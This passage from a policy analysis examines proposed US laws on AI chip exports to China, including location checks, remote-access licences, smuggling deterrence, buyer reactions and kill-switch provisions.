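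*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill also gives Congress power over advanced chip exports. A former White House official told the reporters that the bill would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence requirement could cover Chinese developers who rent chips abroad, a practice that location checks cannot detect.

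### Deterrence and better security abroad

Supporters argue that export conditions make smuggling riskier. Suppose a reseller diverts 1,000 accelerators worth $30 million and makes an extra $10 million. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice a transaction's value, in this case $60 million. If a reseller who is caught loses the profit and pays the full fine, diversion is not worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds about 14%.

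That calculation applies to an established company with assets to lose, but a shell company that closes after one shipment may never pay the fine. Conditions therefore work better if they also require the original seller to keep checking, since NVIDIA or a large server maker cannot close to avoid a fine.

Export conditions may plausibly improve security abroad, but there is less evidence for this. A Gulf buyer that wants 35,000 advanced chips has a strong reason to accept inspections or stricter access controls. But without published terms or inspection results, nobody outside the deals can compare the buyer's data centre with one that faced no conditions. The Chip Security Act's diversion checks would not provide that evidence either, because a server could pass all of them and still have vulnerable firmware.

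### Would buyers turn to Chinese suppliers?

The Semiconductor Industry Association says rushed requirements risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same article describes a letter from companies that support the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, so both sides have commercial interests.

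Huang told Congress that China should be able to buy older generations of American technology so that the country stays dependent on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). His company, NVIDIA, earns money from the sales. Dependence gives Washington influence only while China lacks a good alternative, and the chips could help Chinese companies build better AI in the meantime.

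Chinese suppliers have had few advanced AI chips to spare for foreign customers. In June 2025 a Commerce official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, mostly for companies in China. Huawei may have more to sell now, and buyers who need only modest performance can switch to its chips more easily than those training leading models.

Some governments are buying from both the United States and China. Techkoll reported on 9 December that Malaysia is building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology. This suggests that buyers can reduce their dependence on American chips without abandoning them. It does not show that export conditions caused the decision, since a country might want two suppliers anyway.

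### Foreign control and China's questions to NVIDIA

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in its H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Congress had not passed such a requirement, and NVIDIA denied the allegation, so the proposal alone had given the regulator a reason to question the chip.

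Beijing is not a neutral judge of American chips, because it also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. In October 2025 Huang said that NVIDIA's share of China's advanced-chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. US controls had already blocked the company's best products, so the drop doesn't show how customers elsewhere would react to a location check. China has since objected to the wider set of chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

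Huizenga's version does little to calm other foreign buyers' fear of further restrictions. It specifies that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because the Secretary may still be free to require them. It also requires Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, which could include switching them off.

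Congress could reassure buyers by prohibiting remote shutdown and requiring companies to publish the code that answers location checks. Buyers could then confirm that the code only signs a number. Even if the chip could not be shut down remotely, a buyer would still depend on the United States for new licences, spare parts and firmware updates. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict privacy or data-storage laws.
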